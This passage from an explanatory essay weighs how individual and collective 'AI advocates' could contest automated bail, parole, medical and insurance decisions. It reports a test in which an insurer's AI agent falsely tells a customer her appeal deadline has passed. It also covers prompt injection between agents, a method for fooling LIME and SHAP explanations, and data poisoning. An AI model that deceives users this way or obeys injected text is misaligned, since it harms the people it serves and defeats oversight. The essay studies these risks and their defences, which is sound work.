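If a decision is not automated, there is no model to attack, so adversarial examples, backdoors and prompt injection cannot work, as Matthew Elliott found in Connecticut. Some abuses also become too expensive. The Moscow police, for example, could not have employed enough officers to compare every metro passenger with a list of protesters. But a forged conviction or an inflated charge reaches the judge whether or not software scores the case. Avoiding automation is therefore a weak defence against false data, which is often the easiest thing for an attacker to supply.

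The harm from removing an automated system depends on how well people do the job alone. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the bail score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, so a similar court might lose little by dropping it. But pathologists made better estimates overall with AI advice. If police left identification entirely to people, they would have to rely on witnesses' memories and on examiners who also make many mistakes.

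Medicine probably has the most to lose from giving up these systems. If software helps a hospital find 20 cancers a year that its doctors would have missed, and an attacker hides one, patients as a group are still much better off with the software. In a region with few radiologists, going without it could also mean waiting weeks for a result. This argument is weaker for face searches, because the people who benefit from a solved crime are different from the person who is wrongly jailed. It fails if the attacker is the government, which can target as many people as it wants.

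A hospital can keep much of the software's benefit while restricting how it uses the output. It could let the software flag a scan for a second look but never clear one without a radiologist. If an adversarial example then hid a tumour from the model, the patient would still get the care they would have had without the software, provided the radiologist didn't become less careful because the scan hadn't been flagged. A court could likewise let a risk score support release but never detention. Someone could then no longer get a defendant jailed by forging a conviction to raise his score, but could still help free a dangerous man by deleting a real one.

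## Could an AI advocate protect an individual?

All of these defences rely on a hospital, court or police force to adopt them. An AI advocate is an AI system that would instead act for the patient, defendant or suspect, by checking and contesting decisions about them.

### From online shopping to court

AI agents can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication to offer agents that handle these activities for people while serving the companies' own interests. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for their users, much as a lawyer acts for a client. Such an agent could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. To make this possible, they want broad public access to computing power and to AI models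 that the platforms do not own, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

Their proposal concerns online services, where a shopper whose agent finds a bad deal can go elsewhere and the agent can read a shop's website as easily as its user can. A defendant can't choose another court, and the evidence about a risk score is in databases that he usually can't open. A suspect also has only legal rights to bargain with, where a shopper has money, so an AI advocate can do little for him unless the law gives him access to the evidence and obliges somebody to answer his objections.

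Hospitals are an easier setting, because doctors and patients usually both want the right diagnosis. A patient's advocate could compare the allergies in a new clinical note with those in older records and ask the doctor about any difference. An insurer that refuses to pay for treatment is more like an opponent.

### Checking one risk score

Suppose a county's bail tool adds up points from a published table and recommends detention at 5 points or more. It gives a defendant named Daniel 6 points.

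His advocate first obtains the record used to calculate the score and the version of the points table in force that day. It then checks each entry in the record against its source, such as a signed judgment, the minutes of a hearing or a jail's log.

| Entry in Daniel's record | Points | What the source shows | Score after correcting this entry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge pending when arrested | 1 | A court had dismissed the charge three weeks earlier | 5 |
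| Earlier conviction | 1 | The judgment confirms it | No correction needed |
| Missed hearing in March | 2 | He was in another county's jail that day | 4 |
| Missed hearing in June | 2 | The minutes confirm it | No correction needed |

Next, the advocate recomputes the score. The points add up to 6, so the tool worked properly and the fault is in the entries.

The advocate then tests which errors affect the outcome. Correcting the pending charge alone would leave Daniel at 5 points, still high enough for detention. Correcting the March hearing alone would bring him down to 4, and correcting both would bring him down to 3. Ten disputed entries would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which an ordinary program could test in well under a second.

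Finally, the advocate drafts the challenge. It opens with the March hearing, attaches the jail log and sets out the new total, so a judge can verify it in a few minutes. Daniel's lawyer checks and signs the draft.

A language model would be useful here for reading untidy documents and writing the draft. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic because, unlike a language model, it doesn't make occasional slips.

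A careful lawyer could do all this in an afternoon without AI, but many don't have the time. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, cite a national survey in which almost 75% of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. They also cite a 2019 report that individual defenders in New Orleans had until recently handled more than 19,000 misdemeanour cases a year, which left seven minutes per client.

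### When the formula is secret

Daniel's advocate could finish the job because the county published its table. No such table was available to Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk tool then sold by Northpointe, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

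Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS score, because Northpointe treats the weighting of inputs as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the use of the score in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the developer said he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing.

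The justices pointed out that Loomis had received the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and their answers, one of which said that police had arrested him 12 times before, and he could have disputed any of the answers. An AI advocate could therefore have obtained his record and checked the answers against it. But it could not have recomputed the score, so if police had actually arrested him 9 times, nobody on Loomis's side could have said whether the error changed his score.

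The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Reports must also warn judges that the weighting is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. These warnings may persuade a judge to give the score less weight, but they don't help a defendant find an error in it.

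Another obstacle for Loomis was that the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If a judge says that, proving the score wrong does not help the defendant unless the same error also appears in the criminal history the judge read. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Slides presented to a New Mexico Legislature subcommittee in 2020, *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice*, point out that a defendant without a licence for COMPAS can't see how the score depends on the inputs. An advocate with access to the software could change one answer and see how the score changed, even if the formula stayed hidden.

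*Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by the legal aid lawyer Rebecca Wexler, gives reasons to doubt vendors' claim that disclosure would ruin them. The maker of TrueAllele, which analyses mixed DNA samples, has fought to keep its code from defendants. The maker of its main rival, STRmix, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order, which forbids them to pass it on, and claims 54% of the American market. Disclosure can also reveal faults. When a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over the code of its own DNA program, experts promptly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

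In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use in an official action, which could supply some of the missing information. The dossier would record the system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. The version history would matter to an advocate, because a score recomputed with this year's model proves little about a decision made with last year's. But the proposal is for administrative agencies, so it would not automatically cover a criminal court.

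### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, managed to test a secret formula without any software. He had been in prison for 26 years, since the age of 16, for his part in a robbery in which a man died. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had not broken a prison rule for a decade. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

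Rodríguez found that a staff member had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". He needed to know whether that answer had caused the high score. Other prisoners let him see their COMPAS reports, and he found a man whose answers matched his except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer from "yes" to "no". That prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

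This is the same test Daniel's advocate ran, but with other people's cases instead of the formula. The reassessment is the better evidence, because only one input changed for the same man. The result might not apply exactly to Rodríguez, since the effect of one answer can depend on the others, but it was a good reason to look at his score again.

He complained, and the staff member responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change. Nobody changed it. He filed a formal grievance and wrote to lawyers, but in January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score. The board released him anyway, after hearing about his record and how young he had been at the time of the crime.

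An AI advocate could have found the questionable answer much sooner and kept pressing for the promised correction, but it could not have made the prison act. The answer to Question 19 would also have been harder to dispute than an arrest count, because it is an opinion, and no court file shows whether a prisoner's issues are "notable". An advocate can only present the facts alongside such an entry, in this case ten years without an infraction.

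### Explanations from an opponent

If a vendor won't reveal its formula, a court might order it to explain each decision instead. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to a model's output. LIME makes many altered copies of the person's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how the owner of a biased model can make these methods hide the bias. The altered copies often look unnatural. One might describe a 19-year-old with 30 years of convictions, for example. The owner can therefore train a detector that distinguishes them from real people, and combine two models:

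*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real person, and *g*(*x*) = ψ(*x*) if *x* looks artificial.

Here *f* is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Defendants get their scores from *f*, but the explanation mostly describes ψ. Using data on people whom COMPAS had scored, Slack and colleagues tested the attack with a model that judged real people by race, and it often kept race from appearing as the main reason in the explanation. They built the biased model themselves, so this isn't evidence that any vendor has done the same. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to counter the attack.

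A vendor can also mislead more simply, by choosing how to explain a decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the explanation to be useful, from adversarial ones, where the person who asks for it may use it against the provider. In an adversarial setting, the provider will prefer an explanation that is hard to contest. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model and sometimes the group of people the method compares the affected person with.

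Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about the same person, using a model with 12 inputs. One version of SHAP gave a large role to the first input, while DiCE put most weight on the ninth. A complicated model has no unique measure of how much each input contributed, so none of the four explanations was simply the true one. A vendor could pick whichever explanation suited it without saying anything false.

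Explanations also tend to suit whoever buys the system. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) argues that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to doctors and other decision makers, but not to the patients who might object. Lawyers may also misunderstand the explanations they receive. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) cites research in which lawyers expected an explainable AI tool to back its conclusions with facts and citations, which many systems can't do.

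An AI advocate should therefore ask for a new score based on the corrected facts. Bordt and colleagues think it is generally better to test a model's decisions than its explanations. A court could order Northpointe to rescore Rodríguez with one answer changed, which would show the effect of that answer without revealing the formula. A trick like Slack's would also be less likely to work, because a record with a "no" on question 19 looks like any other real prisoner's.

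Rescoring can expose a wrong input, but it can't show that the model treats people fairly when its inputs are right. Bordt and colleagues say anyone unwilling to trust the owner's discretion on this should insist on a model simple enough to read, such as Daniel's points table.

### Getting a judge to listen

Even a well-founded challenge needs a procedure for hearing it. Between December 2022 and August 2023, Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people, mostly lawyers, in American public defence about software such as face recognition, gunshot detection and DNA analysis. The interviews show the kinds of obstacle that exist, but not how common each one is, and they did not include prosecutors, judges or vendors.

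Some defenders believed that police had hidden their use of face recognition. One said police would mention only that an eyewitness had identified the client. When police do admit to a search, they often call it an investigative lead. Defenders can normally demand a hearing on the reliability of evidence only if the prosecution plans to use it at trial, and the prosecution plans to use the eyewitness instead of the search. One defender has tried to extend these hearings to face searches, but most courts have refused.

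The records can also be incomplete. According to another defender, police were only required to keep a screenshot of the first eight results from a search that returned about 200. If the real culprit ranked ninth, an advocate would have no way to find him.

Defence lawyers who wanted a crime laboratory to rerun its DNA software on a different theory of the case risked revealing their strategy, because some laboratories told the prosecutors about such requests. Read literally, one company's confidentiality agreement barred an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's permission.

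When defence lawyers came close to seriously challenging the software, prosecutors or the company often withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. This helped the client, but the next defendant's lawyer learned nothing about the software's flaws, which is one reason to pool cases.

An AI advocate could help with one problem from the interviews. Some lawyers did not realise that a laboratory had used DNA software, because the report didn't say so plainly. They could have told from how the statistics were worded. Traditional analysis might report that a random person has a 1 in 5 billion chance of sharing the profile. The software compares two explanations and might report that the evidence is 5 billion times more likely under one than under the other. An advocate could check every report that reached the office for the software's wording, and draft a request for its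 settings and test results.

An AI advocate would be less help with judges who, according to the defenders, trusted machines and deferred to the police. Defenders relied on expert witnesses to overcome this, but good experts were scarce and often worked for vendors or the government. An AI advocate could help a lawyer prepare questions for an expert, but it could not testify in the expert's place.

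### Tools that already exist

The closest thing to an AI advocate in everyday use is probably software that helps patients and doctors deal with health insurers. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) describes one approach as trivial to build and says many companies are pursuing it, with varied financial success.

AI models can write good letters asking an insurer to approve treatment in advance. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) evaluated 135 such letters written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models almost always got the drugs, doses and earlier treatments right. They differed more in how well they anticipated reasons for refusal, with average scores ranging from 1.80 to 1.98 out of 2. The letters were weaker on the administrative details that go with a request, and an insurer can turn down a medically sound request over its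 paperwork.

*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes a research prototype in which AI agents analyse why an insurer refused a claim. In a test on 100 claims, the coordinating agent selected all the mandatory steps for every claim. The evaluation also covered qualities such as privacy, readability and cost.

These results show that the tools can do competent paperwork, but not how often that paperwork changes an insurer's decision. There is still no good independent success rate for AI-written appeals. A company's own figure would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 60 out of 100 customers won their appeals, but 50 would have won with a letter they wrote themselves, the tool helped only 10. The mix of insurers also matters, because refusal rates vary widely. In the data behind the claims prototype, the share of claims refused ranged from 5.7% at one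 payer to 28.5% at another.

Defence lawyers have fewer tools made for them. One of Jin and Salehi's interviewees had built software for public defenders, and some offices employ their own technologists, but most can't afford to. Lawyers can also use general legal assistants such as CoCounsel and Vincent to search documents and prepare drafts. These tools can speed up a challenge, but they can't give lawyers access to information withheld as a trade secret.

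DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", tried to replace human lawyers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal features. It also barred the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. Anyone who sells defendants an AI advocate as a substitute for a lawyer should therefore expect to have to prove that it performs like one. The order is about advertising, so it doesn't show that an AI can't do legal work.

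### Invented citations and planted instructions

Language models sometimes cite court cases that don't exist, and a judge who catches one may stop believing the rest of the filing. Daniel's challenge avoids this danger because it depends on a jail log and some addition. For legal arguments, ordinary software can look up every citation in a database and reject any it can't find. The insurance corpus paper also suggests building arguments mainly from passages extracted from authoritative sources. Neither method catches a real case that doesn't support the point, so a lawyer still has to read the cases, which may not happen for a client who gets seven minutes of the lawyer's time.

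An AI advocate also has to read documents from its opponent, who could hide instructions in them. Kapoor and colleagues expect that agents may try to inject prompts into one another. They propose independent clearing houses, servers that would screen dealings between agents and offer a remedy for misconduct. A court could act as the clearing house for filings by checking them for hidden text before passing them on.

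The advocate's design can limit the damage further. If ordinary code checks that the model has given an answer for every entry in Daniel's record, a hidden instruction can't remove the March hearing from the list, though it might still make the model misread the jail log. As in CaMeL, the part that reads the other side's documents should also be unable to send messages. Otherwise a hidden instruction might make it leak the defence's strategy, which several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees wanted to keep from prosecutors for as long as possible.

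### Richer clients and crowded courts

Wealthy defendants could buy better AI advocates. Kapoor and colleagues propose countering this with public access to computing power and good models. They also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. That may work in a market, but it doesn't help a defendant, who can't refuse to deal with the prosecutor.

Extra money soon stops helping with record checks, though. Once an advocate has found both errors in Daniel's file, a more expensive one would find nothing more. Cheap advocates would probably help poor defendants most, since a rich defendant already pays someone to read the file. Money would still matter for complex legal arguments and expert witnesses, so a public defender's office would need funds for those.

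If filing a challenge cost almost nothing, courts could receive far more of them, and prosecutors might respond with AI-written replies. Caputo describes a recent revision of an American air pollution standard that changed a single number but took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. A court with similar delays would keep people like Daniel in jail while they waited.

Whether a court could handle the challenges depends largely on their format. It could require each one to name the disputed entry, attach the source and state the corrected score. If a clerk needed ten minutes to check each challenge, 2,000 a year would take about 333 hours, which one clerk could manage. Long legal arguments would be harder to handle. The insurance corpus paper suggests that a model could sort appeals by how likely they are to have merit, but that model would be another automated decision system, and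 people would learn to write appeals that it ranks highly. If most challenges were right, it would be better to correct the records before anyone calculates a score.

### Responsibility and loyalty

Suppose Daniel's advocate overlooks the jail log and Daniel stays in custody. If a lawyer signed the challenge, she is responsible for it, as she would be for any other filing. A defendant without a lawyer is more exposed, because he might have to answer himself for false statements that his software wrote. Similarly, a Connecticut judge personally sanctioned Matthew Elliott for hiding instructions in his own filing.

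Kapoor and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that link their actions to a person or company. This would help Daniel find out whom to blame, but not whether that person or company owes him anything. Legislators could settle that by making providers liable for negligent work, as lawyers are. Liability would probably raise prices and drive out some free tools, which is a reason to start with AI advocates that work under a lawyer's supervision.

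Kapoor and colleagues admit that researchers are far from being able to ensure that an AI agent stays loyal to its user. They also admit that companies selling advocates would face the same commercial pressures as the platforms, and might later change sides.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes an example of what a disloyal agent might do. In a test, a customer asked an insurer's agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, whether she could appeal against the insurer's refusal to pay for an MRI scan. The agent, acting under instructions, falsely replied that the deadline had passed, when it should have filed the appeal. It was working for the insurer and was not her advocate, but a patient using an insurer's help page might not see the difference. If she believed the agent, she would lose her right to appeal without knowing she had it.

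Before relying on an advocate, buyers can test for this by giving it invented cases in which honest advice would cost its provider money and checking whether the advice changes. They would need to repeat the test after every update. Kapoor and colleagues think that models with openly available weights are probably essential, because users can run them without depending on a company's continued goodwill. Open weights would stop a vendor from quietly changing a model that users already run, but they would not rule out a backdoor planted earlier.

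Who runs the advocate also matters. A court or an insurer would be a poor choice, since the advocate's job is to find their mistakes. A public defender's office depends on public money, as a court does, but its lawyers already owe loyalty to the client, and they could keep the model and the case files on their own computers.

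## What could a collective AI advocate do that an individual one cannot?

An individual AI advocate can show that a decision was wrong, but often not why. Daniel's file recorded that he missed a hearing in March, when he was in another county's jail. The entry would look the same whether the clerk who made it was careless or bribed. A collective AI advocate, which acts for a group of affected people and compares their cases, might find that someone had used the same login to enter false missed hearings for eleven other defendants.

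People have already made such comparisons by hand. Glenn Rodríguez worked out the effect of question 19 from other prisoners' reports. In Los Angeles, someone who saw only his own false gang card would have seen a single mistake. Investigators discovered the scale of the problem only when they followed up one complaint by comparing other cards with video.

### How many cases reveal a pattern

Suppose a bail tool normally recommends detention for 10% of defendants. Somebody then tampers with the records of people from one town, and their rate rises to 15%. An advocate with 100 cases from the town would expect 10 detention recommendations and see about 15.

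To judge whether five extra is a lot, the advocate divides the excess by the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance. For *n* independent cases and a normal rate *p*, the result is

*z* = (observed − expected) / √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

With 100 cases, *z* = (15 − 10) / √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5/3 = 1.7.

With 400 cases, *z* = (60 − 40) / √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 20/6 = 3.3.

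Chance alone would produce 15 or more detentions in 100 cases about 7% of the time, but 60 or more in 400 cases only about 0.1% of the time. Quadrupling the number of cases doubles *z*, because the excess grows in proportion to *n* while the random variation grows only in proportion to √*n*.

This test can't detect an attack on one person, but the pool could still help that person by supplying examples of people who have similar records but different scores.

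### Other causes of the same excess

An excess that chance can't explain may still have an innocent cause. Suppose half of the town's defendants face violent charges, for which the tool recommends detention 20% of the time, and the other half face charges with the usual rate of 10%. The expected rate for the town is then 15%, which is what the advocate observed.

A software update might also have changed the threshold, or the tool might be biased against people from the town. A faulty transfer between databases could have damaged 20 files at once, and then the cases would not be independent and *z* would exaggerate the evidence. If people join the pool only after a bad decision, every case in it will be adverse, so the advocate needs the outcomes of everyone the tool scored, or of a random sample.

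The advocate can rule out some of these causes by comparing each defendant with people from other towns who face the same charge and have a similar history. It can also check whether the excess began on the day of an update. Then it can compare the entries with court files and jail logs, as Daniel's advocate did. If the entries are true, the likely cause is the model, the threshold or the mix of cases. False entries that come mostly from one login and mostly hurt one group suggest tampering, though a badly trained clerk who handles that town's files could produce the same pattern.

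### Learning from complaints

An advocate that can't get data on everyone's outcomes may have to work from complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a test that compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who used the system. The test flags the group if the first share is more than β times the second.

Some groups complain more readily than others, so the test depends on an assumption about reporting. If a group files at most *b* times as many complaints per bad outcome as the average, its true rate of bad outcomes is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, patients over 70 might make up 20% of the people a hospital scans but 40% of those who complain about a missed finding, so β is 2. If *b* is 1.25, software misses findings in their scans at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times as often as average. If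 they file twice as many complaints per missed finding as the average, that alone could explain the excess.

The advocate would want to check after every complaint, but an ordinary test repeated often enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore set a threshold that stays valid under constant checking. They also divide the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. Without this division, testing 200 groups at one in a thousand each would carry up to an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

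Researchers replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version of the test. The reports reached those totals between 22 February and 28 March 2021, well before published studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. The test was impressively fast, although the researchers already knew which illness to look for.

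If two groups are harmed to the same degree, the test will tend to detect the harm to the larger one first. Attackers can therefore avoid detection for longer by choosing a small minority, which is also the easiest kind of group to target with data poisoning. Attackers could also file false complaints to make a properly working system look corrupt, so an advocate would have to verify a sample of complaints before acting on them.

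Hospitals have begun to pool reports in a simpler way. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes SCRIBE, a system that groups recent clinician feedback to look for kinds of error that may affect patient safety.

### Who could run one

| Who runs it | What it could compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' group | Members' scans, notes and insurance refusals from many hospitals | Members often join because something went wrong |
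| Public defender's office | Charges, scores and outcomes across one county | It sees only its own clients |
| Union | Errors that nurses, doctors or prison staff notice at work | Its members may have made the false entries |
| Public body | Any records that the law lets it demand | The government that funds it may also run the system |

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, make the legal case for representative bodies. They argue that a right to an explanation burdens individuals, who rarely have the time or persistence to use it. A biased system may also look fair in each explanation, because the bias can be visible only across all its users. A legal right to explanations that few people can use may create the illusion of a remedy, which they call a "transparency fallacy".

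Under Article 80(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, every member state must let a person authorise a non-profit body to complain to the regulator or go to court on their behalf. The person still has to notice the problem and find a willing body. Article 80(2) also lets states allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation, which would help patients who don't know that software read their scans.

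Article 80(2) is optional, however. In 2018, Edwards and Veale expected Germany to use it, while the British government seemed unwilling, even though Britain already let approved consumer groups bring "super-complaints" to regulators. A separate EU directive also largely covers police and prosecutors, so Article 80 is more useful to patients than to suspects.

A representative body also needs evidence. Edwards and Veale found no reported British case in which a court had ordered a decision support system's source code to be disclosed to litigants. They suggest secure sites with no network connection, where outside analysts could examine the models and data of public systems.

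Because a collective advocate needs no named complainant, it can also act for people who are afraid to come forward. Kayser-Bril, in *Fighting in the Dark*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, spoke to French welfare claimants who would not use their right to request details of the algorithm that assessed them. They feared extra scrutiny because the staff who handle these requests also oversee payments. In November 2023 the researcher Soizic Pénicaud and several organisations obtained the details through freedom of information requests. Statistical analysis then showed that the system treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people as potential fraud risks. At the time of the article, regulators and politicians had not yet decided how to respond.

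### What collective challenges have won

The largest win so far came from ordinary lawyers. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded money back from people on welfare, many of whom owed nothing. Tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman and a Senate committee all failed to stop it. *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025) reports that a class action then led the government to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debt notices.

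The case ended in a settlement, so it created no binding law on automated decisions. Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, advocates and academics about such litigation. One of them, long-serving tribunal member Terry Carney, said that powerful opponents may settle cases one at a time to hide a systemic problem, and that this had helped to delay effective action on Robodebt. An AI advocate that tracked many cases could notice a series of unpublicised settlements, unless their terms required everyone involved to keep them secret.

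A statistical pattern does not automatically amount to a legal claim. Several interviewees thought that Australian discrimination law applies poorly to machines because its drafters had prejudiced people in mind. One litigator found it easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or the institution behind it. They chose well-documented public cases, so their results can't provide a success rate, but they do suggest why some challenges succeed:

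| Challenge | Result |
|---|---|
| British students against an exam-grading algorithm, 2020 | The government withdrew it the same year |
| Arkansas patients against software that cut home-care hours | The state restored some benefits, resisted an audit, and eventually dropped the software |
| Idaho claimants against a secret formula for Medicaid budgets | A 2017 settlement required a replacement, still incomplete in 2026 |
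| Campaigners against the police data platform in Hesse, Germany | The constitutional court struck down its legal basis in 2023 |
| European regulators against Clearview AI | Several fines, which the company has largely avoided paying |

The British government could back down quickly because it had an alternative, the grades that teachers had predicted. Clearview had no European office or assets for regulators to seize. Pi and colleagues conclude that a strong coalition can't make up for a lack of enforcement, and that a court victory is often followed by a second struggle to get the ruling carried out. A collective AI advocate could help with that struggle by continuing to check decisions after the lawyers have moved on.

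The Idaho claimants overcame the state's trade secrecy claim by arguing that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. Their success is a reason for an advocate not to rely only on its statistics. A judge who is unsure what 3.3 standard deviations proves may still easily understand that 400 people were never shown their scores.

Groups can also act before a system does damage. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations campaigned against face recognition in San Francisco, and the city's supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city agencies from using it.

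### Steering a model together

A group can also influence a model directly if its members coordinate changes to their own data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* that a very small share of users can steer what a model learns this way. Their experiments used tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform and a language model that learned to classify the skills in them. The basic strategy is to choose a signal that is otherwise rare and pair it with the desired answer, so that few other examples contradict the pairing.

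Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank patients' intake forms by urgency, and retrains it every year on what doctors later decided. Among 100,000 forms, 50 mention a rare disease, and doctors judged 10 of those cases urgent. A patients' group then asks its members to write the disease's name instead of "joint pain". If 150 members with urgent cases do so, 160 of the 200 forms with that name, or 80%, will be urgent. The model will probably learn to rank such forms highly, although the group changed only 0.15% of all forms and everyone told the truth.

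A hostile group could use the same method for data poisoning, much like the impostors with scripted symptoms that Abtahi and colleagues imagined. If 300 people with minor complaints falsely claimed to have the disease, only 10 of the 350 forms naming it would be urgent, about 3%, and genuine patients might wait longer the following year.

The model cannot distinguish the two campaigns, and a filter that rejected any sudden surge in a phrase would block both. The campaigns differ in whether the forms are true and in who is harmed. Even the honest campaign moves other patients down the queue, including some whose illness has no organised group.

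This method would do nothing for Daniel. His county's points table doesn't learn from new cases, and defendants don't write their own records.

### Speaking for members who disagree

Suppose a hospital offers 400 patients money to stop asking to inspect its software. Most may want to accept, but 30 who lost months of cancer treatment may want the evidence made public. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses told Fraser and Stardust that litigation is a poor way to fix systemic errors because individual litigants usually have good reason to settle.

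AI might help a large group reach a decision. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habermolt* that AI agents could represent people in public deliberation, since few people have time to take part in every debate that affects them. On their platform, an agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. It can then join debates, write an opinion for the user and rank proposed statements. A voting method picks the winning statement. Users can correct anything the agent wrote, and a weekly email shows them one of its riskier contributions.

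According to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), earlier research found that AI representatives predicted people's policy choices better than those people's political orientation did. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) speculates that agents may also come to make contracts for their users, including over sums too small to be worth a person's time.

Results from the platform itself, which had 159 agents and 140 debates, are less encouraging. Agents that wrote from stored memory produced more uniform opinions than those that first interviewed their users about the topic. Average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after interviews, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions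 more distinctive.

In the hospital example, such agents might report broad agreement and leave out the 30 patients who object. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI that silences minority views. An advocate should therefore ask members directly before it accepts a settlement, and let those who disagree leave the group and keep their own claims.

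### Dangers of pooling cases

A complete collective AI advocate for patients or defendants is still a proposal. Class actions, representative bodies and complaint databases exist, and Habermolt is a working platform for general debate. But Dai and colleagues ran their test on past data, and Hardt and Mazumdar's team steered a model trained on CVs rather than on medical or court records.

A collective advocate's pool of scans and criminal records would be an attractive target. A thief could use it for blackmail, and a prosecutor might demand to see it. The advocate can reduce the risk by collecting less. If four defenders' offices each report only that they had 100 cases and 15 detentions, the totals are still 400 and 60, and *z* is still 3.3. But totals wouldn't be enough to show that one login made all the false entries, so the advocate would need more detail once it suspected tampering.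 It could examine the relevant files at a secure site of the kind Edwards and Veale describe.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose an advocate watches 1,000 groups, and somebody is tampering with the records of five of them. If it looks at 100 cases per group and raises an alarm at 15 adverse decisions, it would catch two or three of the five but raise about 70 false alarms. With 400 cases per group and an alarm at 60, it would catch about as many and raise only one false alarm. A false alarm could lead patients to refuse a useful scan or police to investigate an honest clerk, so an alarm should first lead to a private check of the records.

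The hardest case is a state that controls the advocate. A ministry could set the threshold for raising an alarm so high that it was never reached, or use the complaints as a list of people to watch. Independent funding, a published method and a second advocate able to repeat the analysis would help in a country whose courts can enforce these safeguards. In Xinjiang or Moscow, it would be safer to keep the pooled complaints out of the government's reach. Even then, they could only document the pattern. The Russian rights group OVD-Info already counts uses of face recognition against dissenters, but it can't make the police stop using it.
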